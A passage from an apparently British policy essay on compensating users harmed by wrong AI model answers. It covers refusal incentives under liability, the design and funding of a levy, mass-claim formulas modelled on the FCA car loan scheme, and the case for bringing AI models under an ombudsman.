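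AI providers could also exploit gaps in a scheme's coverage. If a scheme covered only paid accounts, for example, a provider would have less reason to fix mistakes in its free version. But a scheme needs to exclude some claims, including made-up ones and those for losses from a market fall after sound investment advice. A man who had already withdrawn his pension could question an assistant until it gave a wrong answer, then claim that he had relied on it. Checking whether the conversation took place after the withdrawal would expose the false claim.

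### When refusing is cheaper than answering

A provider can also avoid claims by refusing to answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about pension tax. It gives 950 of them a correct answer that saves them £500 each, and the other 50 a wrong answer that costs them £5,000 each. Together, the users gain £475,000 and lose £250,000, so they are £225,000 better off.

If the provider has to compensate all 50, it pays £250,000, and it may have earned £1,000 from the conversations. It would rather refuse all 1,000 questions, although its users would lose a useful service. A human adviser who charges £500 can include the cost of mistakes in the fee, which the provider of a free chatbot can't do.

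Users are sometimes better off when an assistant refuses to answer. With these figures, the answers do more harm than good once more than about 9% are wrong, and an assistant with a higher error rate than that should probably stop answering. The figures are invented, and the real break-even point would differ for every topic.

The alternative to a chatbot is often no advice at all. Only about 9% of British adults received regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year to May 2024, according to the FCA's Financial Lives survey. Free help exists for some questions. The man with the pension could, at 60, book a free appointment with Pension Wise, a government-backed guidance service, so a chatbot that refused to advise him and sent him there would do him little harm. But the woman with flashes in her eye needed to be told to go to hospital that day. If the chatbot had only said that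 it could not discuss medical symptoms, she might still have waited two weeks.

There is little direct evidence on how liability would change what assistants refuse. Anthropic's models gave more legal advice after the company dropped its restriction, which suggests that providers can quite easily change how willing their assistants are to answer. But the newer models also differed in other ways, so dropping the restriction may not explain the whole increase.

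Under the payment-fraud rules, banks delayed or questioned more payments, but mainly the riskier ones, and the number of transfers kept growing. This is only partly reassuring for AI advice, because a bank that stopped offering transfers would soon lose its customers, while a general-purpose assistant could stop answering questions about pension tax without most of its users ever noticing.

A scheme could compensate people only when an answer falls below a reasonable standard, instead of after every error, so that providers have less reason to avoid questions. It could also judge providers on claims per million questions answered instead of total claims, which they can reduce by answering less. Regular tests with ordinary questions would show whether a provider had reduced its claims by giving better answers or fewer answers.

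In the deadline case, the assistant could have avoided the mistake without refusing to answer. It didn't need the date of the dismissal to warn the woman that the limit might be only three months and give her the number of Acas's free helpline while she still had time to act.

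## Who would pay the levy, and on what basis

If the woman who missed her tribunal deadline complained to a new AI ombudsman, somebody would have to pay the caseworker whatever the outcome, and compensate the woman if she won. The same company need not pay for both.

### Running costs and two kinds of award

The scheme has to pay for caseworkers, computers and offices even when it receives few complaints. Awards are a separate cost. Solvent providers can pay the awards made against them, so a common fund would be needed only for awards against failed providers or under a no-fault scheme.

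A levy would have to finance any common fund and any running costs that case fees don't cover. It would be much smaller if providers paid awards themselves.

### From 75p a user to 11p

Suppose a British scheme covers assistants with 20 million users and receives one complaint a year for every 2,000 users. The ombudsman upholds 40% of complaints, the average award is £1,500, and each complaint costs £900 to handle. All these figures are assumptions.

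20,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10,000 complaints

10,000 × 40% × £1,500 = £6 million in awards

10,000 × £900 = £9 million in handling costs

The total is £15 million, or 75p per user. If providers pay their own awards, the levy doesn't have to cover £6 million of that. A case fee of £680, the amount the Financial Ombudsman Service charges, would cover another £6.8 million, leaving £2.2 million for the levy, or 11p per user. If a common fund paid all the awards instead, the levy would be £8.2 million, or 41p per user.

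The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column is the levy after case fees, with providers paying their own awards.

| Assumption changed | Complaints | Awards | Handling | Total per user | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | £6m | £9m | £0.75 | £2.2m |
| One complaint per 10,000 users | 2,000 | £1.2m | £1.8m | £0.15 | £0.44m |
| One complaint per 500 users | 40,000 | £24m | £36m | £3.00 | £8.8m |
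| Average award of £300 | 10,000 | £1.2m | £9m | £0.51 | £2.2m |
| Average award of £5,000 | 10,000 | £20m | £9m | £1.45 | £2.2m |
| One event adds 100,000 claims | 110,000 | £66m | £99m | £8.25 | £24.2m |

The levy depends heavily on the number of complaints, which is hard to estimate, but not on the size of the average award. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 199,000 complaints this year, roughly one for every 280 of the country's about 55 million adults. AI users might complain less often, because many never discover the mistake, or more often, because a chatbot can write the complaint for them.

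The last row probably has handling costs that are too high and awards that are too low. If thousands of people had received the same wrong answer, the ombudsman might uphold far more than 40% of their claims, and after the first few decisions each claim would take less work. The Financial Ombudsman Service budgeted £31 million for casework over two years to close 75,000 complaints about car loan commission, or about £410 each. At that rate, handling 100,000 claims would cost £41 million instead of £90 million, and the £680 fees would more than cover it. Some firms have already objected to paying the full fee for car loan cases.

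### What a complaint really costs

An assumed handling cost of £900 per case is optimistic. The Financial Ombudsman Service spent £1,029 per case in 2024/25, and its figures for the next two years are £1,219 and £991. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, proposes a budget of £22.8 million for 2027/28 and expects to resolve about 15,500 complaints (Rose, 2026, *'Polluter pays' means profession set to pay less for LeO*), which is about £1,470 per complaint.

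When the handling cost per complaint rises, the levy rises by a larger percentage, because the case fee stays the same. At £1,219 per complaint, handling 10,000 complaints would cost £12.2 million, and the levy would rise from £2.2 million to £5.4 million. At £1,470 per complaint, the levy would be £7.9 million.

Cost per case also depends on how many cases there are. For 2025/26 the Financial Ombudsman Service budgeted for 270,000 resolutions at £1,029 each. It now expects to have resolved only 216,300, and although it spent about £14 million less than planned, the cost per resolution rose to £1,219.

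About £600 of this year's £991 pays for direct casework, and the rest is overhead. If the imaginary AI scheme had the same £600 of direct cost per complaint and £3 million of fixed overhead, 10,000 complaints would still cost £9 million, but 2,000 would cost £4.2 million, or £2,100 each, and the levy would have to rise to £2.8 million. The table's figure of £0.44 million for a quiet year is therefore much too low, unless an existing ombudsman took on the work and shared its overhead.

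### Which company should pay

The provider is the most practical payer because the user knows its name, and it has the record of the conversation and decides what warnings to show. If the fault lies in a model the provider bought from another company, it can try to recover the cost under their contract.

Charging model developers instead would mean collecting from fewer companies, and developers are often better placed to correct a fault. But developers also sell the same models for programming, translation and customer service, much of which has nothing to do with advice. If both companies owed a charge for each user, the same person would be counted twice.

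It is also hard to define "developer". In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether the term should include a company that adapts somebody else's model. They warn that a charge on any form of training would encourage companies to use models unchanged. They are discussing taxes meant to deal with harms such as higher electricity prices and lost jobs, not compensation for bad advice, but the warning applies here too. A start-up that retrained a model on British pension tax would owe more than one that used it unchanged.

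Some businesses that use an assistant to serve customers are already covered by an ombudsman. A bank with a chatbot pays the Financial Ombudsman Service's levy, and its customers can complain to the service about the bank's regulated business. A second levy on the chatbot would charge the bank twice for much the same protection. Exempting services already under an ombudsman would prevent this.

Taxpayers could pay too. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes guarantee funds for harm from AI that would use neither public money nor contributions from users, because the aim is to change how the industry behaves. That is a good reason not to use taxpayers' money for awards, but a weaker reason to make providers pay all the setup costs, since taxpayers already support the courts that a cheap complaints service would relieve. Even reforming an existing ombudsman is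 expensive. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects its current programme to cost about £7 million by March 2028. A government loan could cover a new scheme's first year, with providers repaying it later.

### What to charge them on

A levy needs a base, meaning the quantity on which each company's share depends. Each of the obvious bases has a different weakness:

| Base | What it rewards | How a provider could avoid it | Do the data exist? |
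|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Giving the service away | Sell the assistant in a bundle and assign it little of the price | Partly, because accounts often combine AI with other products |
| Users | Having few users, however bad the answers | Leave out people who don't log in | Yes, though companies define an active user differently |
| Usage | Short answers | Move work to a system that the levy doesn't measure | Yes for quantity, but not for topic |
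| Upheld complaints | Fewer wrong answers, or fewer decided complaints | Settle early or make complaining difficult | Not until the scheme has been running for some time |

Three hypothetical providers share the £2.2 million levy in the example. Together they account for its 20 million users and 4,000 upheld complaints.

| | Free chatbot | Assistant sold with office software | Pension app |
|---|---|---|---|
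| Users | 15m | 4.8m | 200,000 |
| UK revenue from the assistant | £60m | £135m | £5m |
| Upheld complaints | 2,800 | 800 | 400 |
| Levy by users | £1.65m | £528,000 | £22,000 |
| Levy by revenue | £660,000 | £1,485,000 | £55,000 |
| Levy by upheld complaints | £1.54m | £440,000 | £220,000 |

Revenue is a poor guide to harm when most people use assistants for free. In the table, the free chatbot accounts for 70% of the upheld complaints, but its provider pays 30% of a revenue levy. The office software company could also attribute only £35 million of its revenue to the assistant, which would double its competitors' bills. A levy on profits would be worse, because it would collect nothing from companies that lose money.

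Usage usually means tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Providers count them to bill business customers. But a programmer's AI agent may use more tokens in an afternoon than the man with the pension does in a year. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on the electricity AI uses to encourage models that produce fewer tokens, and a tax on tokens would presumably do so more directly. That would be perverse for advice, since warning the man with the pension about the higher tax band would have required extra tokens.

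A levy could count only conversations about money, law and health. Somebody would then have to sort millions of private conversations by topic, and the provider would have a financial incentive to misclassify those that count, for example by labelling a question about pensions as arithmetic.

In principle, the fairest basis for the levy is to charge each provider according to the complaints upheld against it, a form of experience rating. This can't work in the first year, because there will be no complaints to count. Records of past compensation can't be used instead, because they cover far too few cases to set a charge for each provider. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that compensation followed only 65 of the AI incidents it examined, about 6%, and that AI companies paid in 53 of those cases.

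A scheme can look biased if its income rises whenever it finds against a company. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) consulted on fees that would depend on whether it upheld the complaint. According to its summary of the responses, opponents raised this concern and said the result of a case is a poor measure of the work it took. Charging by the stage a case reached had much wider support. A levy can avoid the appearance of bias by fixing the total first and using upheld complaints only to divide it among companies.

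The number of users is probably the best initial basis for the levy, because it covers free services and is fairly easy to check. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms above a certain size to publish their average monthly users in the EU twice a year. Once the scheme had two or three years of decisions, a growing part of each provider's share could be based on the complaints upheld against it.

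### Assistants with many uses, small firms and published models

A general-purpose assistant may answer one question about pensions for every thousand about recipes. A levy that counts each consumer once, whatever they ask, is crude but cheap to administer. It could exclude work accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service's levy already counts only a firm's business with consumers, and the FCA's *Regulatory fees and levies* proposed keeping that definition. The Financial Ombudsman Service explains that changing it would have had little effect on the levy but would have given firms more to report.

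The FCA's final fee and levy rates for 2026/27 differed from the draft rates because the underlying data had changed, even though the base for those charges was settled. A new AI levy would have less reliable data, so it would need a way to correct bills afterwards.

Faivre and Cen suggest that lawmakers could avoid defining AI by taxing companies that advertise their products as AI. A levy on advice could similarly apply only to products that companies advertise for help with money, law or health. It would cover the pension app but miss most general-purpose assistants, even though people use them for all three.

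Small companies need some relief, but exempting those below a threshold means that a company crossing it suddenly owes the full levy. If the levy is 11p per user and companies with up to 100,000 users are exempt, the next user costs a growing company £11,000. Faivre and Cen warn that companies restructure to stay below such limits. It would be better to leave the first 100,000 users out of every provider's count, so that the next one costs 11p, and to treat companies under the same ownership as one provider.

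A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no users to count and often no revenue. Download counts would not work as a basis for the levy either, because one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Faivre and Cen mention exempting such models, which they call open-weight, from taxes aimed at harm done for profit. For a redress levy, the exemption should cover publishing the model but not running it for the public. Otherwise a company could publish its model, keep offering a popular assistant that runs on it, and pay nothing.

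### Before or after the claims

Case fees come in as cases are handled, but a common fund can collect its levy either in advance or once it has claims to pay. Collecting afterwards is cheaper to administer, and companies don't pay for claims that never arise. But under this arrangement a start-up that collapses will have paid nothing towards the claims it leaves behind, and the surviving companies have to cover them in what may already be a bad year.

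Advance payments are steadier, and every provider contributes before anyone knows which will fail. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* recommends them for this reason and because companies accept risk-based charges more readily when they pay ahead, though it notes that advance funding can collect too much. The Financial Ombudsman Service is not a compensation fund, but it has the same difficulty with surplus money. In 2024 it held 8.9 months of operating costs in reserve. It cut its levy from £110 million to £70 million to use up the excess, then had to raise it again two years later.

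According to the 2019 proposal, an AI fund would probably not need to collect more after a large shock, because such shocks are very unlikely. Providers now give millions of people answers from the same model, so that assumption no longer looks safe. A modest advance levy, with a power to collect more later, would suit AI better than either method alone.

The Financial Ombudsman Service already combines the two for case fees. It bills its largest users for 80% of their expected fees each quarter and settles the difference later. It first proposed this for firms with more than 25 cases a year, but raised the threshold to 300 after hearing concerns about smaller firms' paperwork and cash flow.

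### How to pay for a bad year

Suppose one provider's mistake causes the event with 100,000 claims. Under the original assumptions, that provider would pay £60 million in awards and £68 million in case fees if it were solvent, and the levy would cover the remaining £22 million of handling costs. If it failed before paying anything, the other providers would have to pay the full £150 million, or £7.50 per user.

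Reserves are the simplest protection, but they can't cover an event of that size. For a scheme that spends £9 million a year, the Financial Ombudsman Service's target of three to five months' costs would mean holding £2.3 million to £3.8 million. That is enough to pay staff while a court case delays decisions. The Financial Ombudsman Service calculates that it would lose about £7 million in fees if it closed 10,000 fewer car loan cases, and it has said it might ask firms for more money during the year if those cases are badly delayed.

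The scheme could spread the cost by borrowing. If it borrowed £150 million at 6% and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, it would need £35.6 million a year, or about £1.78 per user. Lenders would want to know that the scheme could compel providers to pay the levy for all five years, including any that later considered leaving the British market.

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers and funds. In return for a premium, a reinsurer might agree to pay £100 million of the cost after the scheme had paid the first £20 million. If it had to pay the full £100 million once in twenty years, it would expect to pay £5 million a year on average, and it would charge more than that to cover its own costs and risk. For AI advice, nobody knows whether such a loss would happen once in twenty years or once in three. Several apps may run on the same model, so one fault could produce claims against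 all of them at once. A reinsurer might therefore charge a very high premium or refuse to provide cover.

The government could lend to the scheme when its other money ran out. After several banks failed in 2008, Britain's deposit protection fund borrowed about £20 billion of public money, and levies on the industry paid the interest. A loan for AI claims would be far smaller, but it should still carry interest, or taxpayers would be subsidising the companies whose mistakes caused the losses.

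A cap on the levy protects companies from a sudden bill but does not reduce the loss. If the law limited the levy to £1 per user, the scheme could raise £20 million a year. After £2.2 million of ordinary running costs, it would need more than eight years to pay off £150 million, even without interest. Legislators who set a cap should also decide whether claimants, a lender or the government will wait for the money, a choice Australia left to a minister.

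### Who bears the cost in the end

The company that pays a levy may not bear its cost. Faivre and Cen say a company can respond to a tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something less heavily taxed, or passing the cost to customers. A provider with a £20-a-month subscription could easily add 75p a year to the price. A free service can't do that, but it could show more advertisements, allow fewer questions or give its users a cheaper model. Moving users to a cheaper model would be a bad result for a redress scheme, because it might make more mistakes.

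Users who end up paying 11p or 75p a year would get a complaints service that is free to use. A flat charge per user is still somewhat unfair, because a student pays as much as an executive, and people who only ask for recipes help fund other people's pension disputes. Charging providers for the awards made against them keeps most of the cost away from these users.

Another objection is that taxing something as useful as AI could slow investment and productivity. Faivre and Cen take this risk seriously, but they have in mind broad taxes on AI services, profits or data centres. A levy of £2.2 million across an entire national market is unlikely to have much effect on investment or productivity, though a large uncapped fund might.

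The case fees give careful providers more reason to object. In the example, the ombudsman rejects 6,000 complaints and providers pay £680 for each, so they pay £4.1 million for cases they won, almost twice the levy. Charging only for upheld complaints would solve this, but the fee would then have to be £1,700 to raise the same money, and the scheme would again have a financial interest in finding against providers.

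The Legal Ombudsman plans a compromise between a levy and case fees. It now gets 94% of its income from a levy on lawyers and about 5% from case fees, and it wants to raise the fees' share to 20%. Rose reports that lawyers would pay £200 if a complaint ended early, £750 after an investigation and £1,500 after a final decision. The ombudsman would waive the fee if the lawyer had taken all reasonable steps to resolve the complaint and the ombudsman either dismissed it or found in the lawyer's favour. Lawyers would also normally pay £400 for failing to give the client a final response within eight weeks. A similar rule would be useful for AI companies that have never run a complaints desk.

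The Law Society fears that the new fees would push solicitors to settle meritless complaints. Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman fee reforms risk widening the justice gap* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the fees would depend less on fault than they do now. The waiver partly addresses these concerns, but a firm can't be sure of getting it.

Finally, a levy could help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals. Some respondents to the Financial Ombudsman Service's budget consultation worried that small firms would bear too much of its rising levy. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can be easier on small companies than other kinds of regulation, since every company already has to deal with tax. Not counting each company's first 100,000 users would help small companies further, and would halve the pension app's bill.

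But the levy is the smallest part of what the pension app would owe. At the assumed 40% uphold rate, its 400 upheld complaints imply 1,000 in total, so it would owe £680,000 in case fees and £600,000 in awards. That is over a quarter of its revenue, and it might well go out of business. It also generates one complaint for every 200 users, ten times the average, and exempting it from awards would leave its customers to pay for its mistakes. It would be more reasonable to allow it a few free cases or more time to pay.

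## Mass claims, foreign providers and control of the scheme

Other people would probably get the same wrong answer as the man with the pension, since an assistant can repeat a mistake to thousands of people in a day. Mills warns that a fault in a shared model could also spread quickly through many firms.

Suppose 20,000 people withdraw too much from their pensions after an AI gives them similar answers. An ombudsman could investigate every complaint, but caseworkers would repeatedly ask the provider for the same test results and consider the same warning. Two caseworkers might still reach opposite conclusions about nearly identical conversations. Only people who noticed the mistake would complain, although the provider could search its records for everyone who received a similar answer.

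### The car loan scheme

British financial law already lets the FCA order financial firms to find and pay their customers if firms have widely broken their obligations and caused losses that a court would compensate. The FCA (2026) used this power on 30 March 2026 to set up a compensation scheme for car loans.

Lenders had paid commission to the dealers who arranged the loans, often without the borrower knowing. Some dealers could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. In *Johnson v FirstRand* (2025), the Supreme Court found that one such loan had created an unfair relationship between lender and borrower. According to King & Spalding (2026), the scheme requires lenders to presume that a relationship was unfair, and that the unfairness caused a loss, if they did not adequately disclose one of the relevant arrangements. Nobody therefore has to establish what each borrower would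 have done years ago if the lender had disclosed the arrangement.

The FCA (2026) covers loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. To qualify, a borrower must not have known about at least one of these arrangements:

- The dealer could adjust the interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan.
- The dealer had to give one lender exclusivity or first refusal.

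The scheme excludes interest-free loans and loans with very small commissions. It also excludes unusually large loans, whose borrowers can complain individually.

About 90,000 borrowers whose cases closely resemble *Johnson* would get back the whole commission, plus interest. Most others would get the average of the commission and an estimated loss. For loans from April 2014 onwards, the estimate assumes that fair treatment would have cut the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan, by 17% of its actual level. A 10% rate becomes 8.3%. On a four-year loan of £10,000 with £700 of commission, the calculation is roughly:

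Estimated loss = £12,075 repaid at 10% – £11,718 at 8.3% = £357

Compensation = (£357 + £700) ÷ 2 = about £530, plus interest

A cap reduces about a third of these payments. Among other limits, nobody in this group can get more than 90% of the commission plus interest. That limit would be £630 for this borrower, who would still get the full payment.

The 17% comes from comparing loans on which dealers could adjust the rate with loans on which they could not. The FCA (2026) told analysts that the rates on these loans had averaged 10.5% and 9.1% respectively since April 2014. The gap was wider in earlier years, so the scheme uses 21% for older loans. Because the scheme relies on averages, it will pay some borrowers too much and others too little.

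The scheme covers 12.1 million loans. The FCA expects 75% of eligible borrowers to take part and receive an average of £829 per loan. Lenders would pay about £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs. The FCA estimates that dealing with the complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more.

### A formula under challenge

It is still unclear whether the scheme will survive. Three lenders and a consumer organisation have challenged it in the Upper Tribunal, and Gowling WLG notes that opponents attack it both for favouring consumers and for favouring lenders. The tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026. It later delayed the hearing to allow expert evidence and to make the FCA disclose more about its calculations, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*.

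On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category when calculating the 17%. It expects the correction to change the figure by less than one percentage point and average compensation by less than £10 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). The hearing is due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, but the FCA is discussing with the court and the challengers whether its error affects the timetable. The FCA has also asked Barclays to pause the settlements the bank was offering its own customers.

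Payments under the scheme are unlikely before the end of 2027, according to MoneySavingExpert's *Barclays to offer EARLY car finance mis-selling payouts* (2026). The FCA first paused complaints in January 2024, so some people will have waited nearly four years. A compensation formula replaces millions of small disputes with one large dispute over the formula, for which both sides can afford good lawyers.

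### Whether a formula could suit AI conversations

The FCA could not use this power against an ordinary chatbot provider, which is outside its supervision and might not legally owe its users anything. Parliament would need to create both the power and the obligation to pay.

A formula would also be harder to design. Car loan claims differ mainly in numbers that lenders hold, whereas claims about AI advice differ in what users typed, how they understood the answer and what they did next. But a formula could work for the pension error if it covered only people who asked whether withdrawing everything at once would affect their tax, got the false answer and then withdrew the money. Tax records would show roughly how much extra tax each person had paid.

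The remaining question is how many would have withdrawn everything anyway. Suppose 50% of the people who got the false answer withdrew everything, compared with 20% of similar people who got a correct one. The false answer would then account for 30 of every 50 withdrawals, or 60%. Paying everyone 60% of the extra tax would give the man £10,800 of his £18,000.

Some people with strong evidence that they relied on the answer would prefer to claim individually. If many did so, 60% would be too generous for those who remained, and the scheme would need to recalculate the percentage. It would also have to link the AI provider's record of the conversation, the pension company's record of the withdrawal and the tax authority's record of the bill. Users would probably have to agree to this, so the provider could find possible victims but could not pay them automatically.

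A formula suits the other cases less well. A provider could identify people who got the wrong tribunal deadline, but the value of a lost claim depends on the strength of the case. If a faulty agent left 10,000 households uninsured for a weekend, most would lose nothing, and the few with burst pipes would need individual assessments. The scheme could still decide once, for all of them, whether the agent should have started the new policy before cancelling the old one. Injuries such as the damaged eye would each need a medical assessment.

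### Complaints written by AI

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, says in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI can help people with language difficulties or neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened. Harris also describes submissions that cite invented laws and past decisions, which caseworkers then have to check.

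Claims firms and lawyers send some of the worst examples. Some have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that contained several errors. A caseworker reading at two minutes a page would need nearly seven hours to get through one, and the client may be paying up to 30% of any award for it. The Financial Ombudsman Service also finds that in some types of case, heavy use of AI makes people less willing to compromise, so more cases need a final decision. Banks and other firms are receiving similar complaints, but these have not yet caused serious operational problems for them.

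A scheme for AI advice could limit the damage with a short form on which users supply the conversation and state what they did and what they lost. It could use AI to group similar complaints, if people checked the groups and decided the cases. The man with the pension might also ask the assistant that misled him to write his complaint. Its provider would have a financial interest in a weak complaint, so someone independent should test how well assistants help with complaints about their own providers.

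Eventually a customer's AI agent might complain to a bank's AI agent. The ombudsman has asked the FCA for clear expectations about records and access to a human in such disputes. At best, the customer's agent would find £40 of missing interest and the bank's system would repay it within a minute. But an agent can also take every refusal to the ombudsman at almost no cost, and a bank charged a fee for each case might pay every small claim, valid or not. A scheme could reasonably require customers to confirm personally that they want to take a complaint to the ombudsman.

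### Making foreign providers join, answer and pay

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are American. A British financial firm can lose its permission to do business if it doesn't accept the ombudsman's decisions, but these companies have no such permission. A new law could make membership of an ombudsman scheme a condition of offering an assistant to consumers in Britain.

The European Union has tried something similar with social media. Article 21 of its Digital Services Act lets users seek an independent review when a platform removes their post, suspends their account or refuses to remove something they reported. National regulators certify the bodies that carry out these reviews. Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* explains that a body applying for certification in Ireland must have suitable expertise and be independent of platforms and users, including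 financially.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight countries. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and platforms cover the costs. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, every platform except small and very small businesses must cooperate. So the law has largely solved the problem of membership, but the decisions are not binding, and platforms only have to engage with the process in good faith.

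Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows what one of these bodies achieved between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Disputes and decisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Disputes received | Over 24,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 |
| Decided for the user after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Decided for the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

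The default decisions, 72% of the total, mostly arose because the platform had not supplied the content. Results were worst for suspended accounts, where the centre could review the evidence in fewer than 150 of over 5,000 eligible disputes. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the content. In 2025 YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube and the centre later agreed on a way to share the data. An AI scheme should settle how user data will be shared before it opens, because conversations about debt or illness are more sensitive than most social media posts.

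Compliance varies widely between platforms. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German body where two of them work. The outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms, although the same law applied to both companies. Appeals Centre Europe made over 1,000 decisions on complaints from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

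A default decision would be much more powerful if it were binding and awarded money. Suppose the man with the pension supplied his copy of the conversation and proof of his tax bill, and the provider sent nothing within 30 days. The ombudsman could award him £18,000, and a British court could enforce the award against the provider's British subsidiary or bank account. If the provider had neither, the man might need to enforce the award through an American court, which could easily cost more than £18,000.

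It would be better to require foreign providers to appoint a British representative and keep a deposit or suitable insurance in the country. Large companies could do this easily. A small foreign provider might ignore the law. Regulators could then ask app stores to remove its app, but people could still use its website. The EU has not settled these questions either. A study for the European Commission is examining data sharing and whether dispute outcomes can be enforced across borders (Tar, 2026, *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*).

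### Who controls the scheme

Under Article 21 the user chooses the body and the platform pays it. A body that decides for users more often might therefore attract more cases and more income. Appeals Centre Europe shows no clear sign of favouring users for this reason, since it sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it could properly review. A single AI ombudsman with a fixed budget would have no financial incentive to favour users.

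Neither AI companies nor a government courting AI investment should appoint the people who run the scheme. A regulator appoints the Financial Ombudsman Service's board, which is a reasonable model, but no British regulator supervises general-purpose assistants as a whole. A parliamentary committee could approve the chief ombudsman for a single fixed term, so that the ombudsman would not need to please a minister to be reappointed.

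The scheme would also need staff who can read an agent's activity log and run tests on an old model. Many people with these skills have worked for the companies concerned or own shares in them. The scheme could publish its experts' interests and keep experts off cases involving their recent employers.

User Rights publishes anonymised decisions, and Eder and colleagues argue that clear reasons help users judge whether a court case is worthwhile. A conversation with an AI can identify someone even without a name, so an AI ombudsman should publish the wrong statement, the model version and the reasons for its decision rather than the full conversation.

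A right of appeal makes little sense for a £1,500 complaint, but a decision about 20,000 similar answers could cost a provider many millions. A tribunal could hear an appeal on points of law in one test case while caseworkers collected evidence for the others. The appeal would need a strict timetable, or claimants could wait as long as the car borrowers did.

The ombudsman should have to report recurring errors to providers and regulators. Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that even non-binding decisions reveal patterns in platforms' mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs, sent examples to EU regulators in April 2026, but most of the offending content stayed online. Providers should therefore also have to reply to reports and correct the errors by a deadline.

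Suppose six people complained in early November 2026 that an assistant had wrongly told them the new six-month tribunal limit applied to dismissals before October. If the ombudsman alerted the provider that week, the provider could correct the answer and message everyone who had received it. The woman in the deadline case would still have had until 19 November to contact Acas, and somebody dismissed on 30 September would have had until 29 December. The ombudsman should also alert regulators, because another company's app might be giving the same answer.

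### One body or three

Separate bodies for money, law and health would understand their subjects better than a single body would. The Financial Ombudsman Service already knows pensions, and the Legal Ombudsman knows how a competent lawyer deals with a deadline. But a woman who has just lost her job might ask an assistant, in one conversation, about the tax on her payoff, her tribunal claim and the pains in her chest. Three bodies would ask the provider for the same records and could disagree about whether the same warning was adequate. A complaint about an AI agent that booked the wrong flight might fall outside all three remits.

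The European bodies show that the boundaries of a scheme can be confusing. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those rejections were for cases that fell outside Article 21. Each new body also has to set up its own arrangements with every platform. Austria's body reported that the complicated process of setting these up had hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases.

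One cross-sector body looks better for AI advice than a separate body for each sector, because the hardest evidence to get and interpret is about the assistant, whatever the user asked. The body could pay a tax adviser or an eye surgeon for an opinion when it needed one. Health complaints would still need their own team, since a caseworker who can calculate the tax on a pension withdrawal may not be able to judge how much sight a patient lost because of a two-week delay.

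## Proposals to bring AI assistants under an ombudsman

Building on an existing ombudsman would be quicker than setting up a new one, and the Financial Ombudsman Service already handles complaints about pensions, insurance and investments. The argument for extending its remit to AI assistants goes like this:

1. People rely on AI assistants much as they rely on human advisers.
2. Many users wrongly expect compensation if an answer costs them money.
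3. Regulated firms pay for redress, and the AI assistants that compete with them do not.
4. An ombudsman could decide complaints about AI answers.
5. The ombudsman's remit should therefore cover AI assistants.

### Reliance and false expectations

Many people now ask AI questions that an adviser might once have answered. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that about 80% of the less experienced investors in the FCA's July survey of young investors had used AI for help with investing. People who use an assistant don't necessarily rely on it, and most who shop for financial products with AI's help also check another source. A free chatbot that puts a warning under every answer is also very different from an adviser who charges a fee, claims professional knowledge and expects the client to act on the recommendation.

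These differences matter less than they seem to, because an ombudsman considers whether the person complaining relied on the answer, not whether the average user would. Someone who never believed the answer would lose their complaint. The lack of a fee doesn't rule out a complaint either, since customers with free current accounts can complain about their banks. Berkeley Burke, which accepted a fraudulent land scheme into a customer's pension, lost its case although it had given no advice. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that some users reasonably act on what an assistant tells them, which is hard to deny.

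False expectations are a weaker reason to extend the remit. A passenger who wrongly believes that her air ticket includes travel insurance can't claim on it, and the sensible response is to make the ticket clearer. Supporters of an ombudsman can reply that warnings have already failed, because most of the young investors knew that AI makes mistakes and many still thought regulation covered it. But the usual warning is about accuracy, not about what happens after an error. Nobody appears to have tested a warning such as "You cannot take a complaint about this answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service." If it worked, some users would check their answers, and the rest could still lose money but would know that they had no recourse to the ombudsman.

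### The cost to regulated rivals

Financial firms favour the argument about competition. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, wants any change to the regulatory perimeter to maintain "a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

In a hypothetical case, an adviser charges £500 to plan a pension withdrawal, and one client in 200 wins an £18,000 award. The awards then cost an average of £90 per client, nearly a fifth of the price, and levies add to that. A chatbot provider can answer the same question without setting aside money for either. Regulated firms also told Mills that the rules stop them from offering the kind of personalised help that chatbots give.

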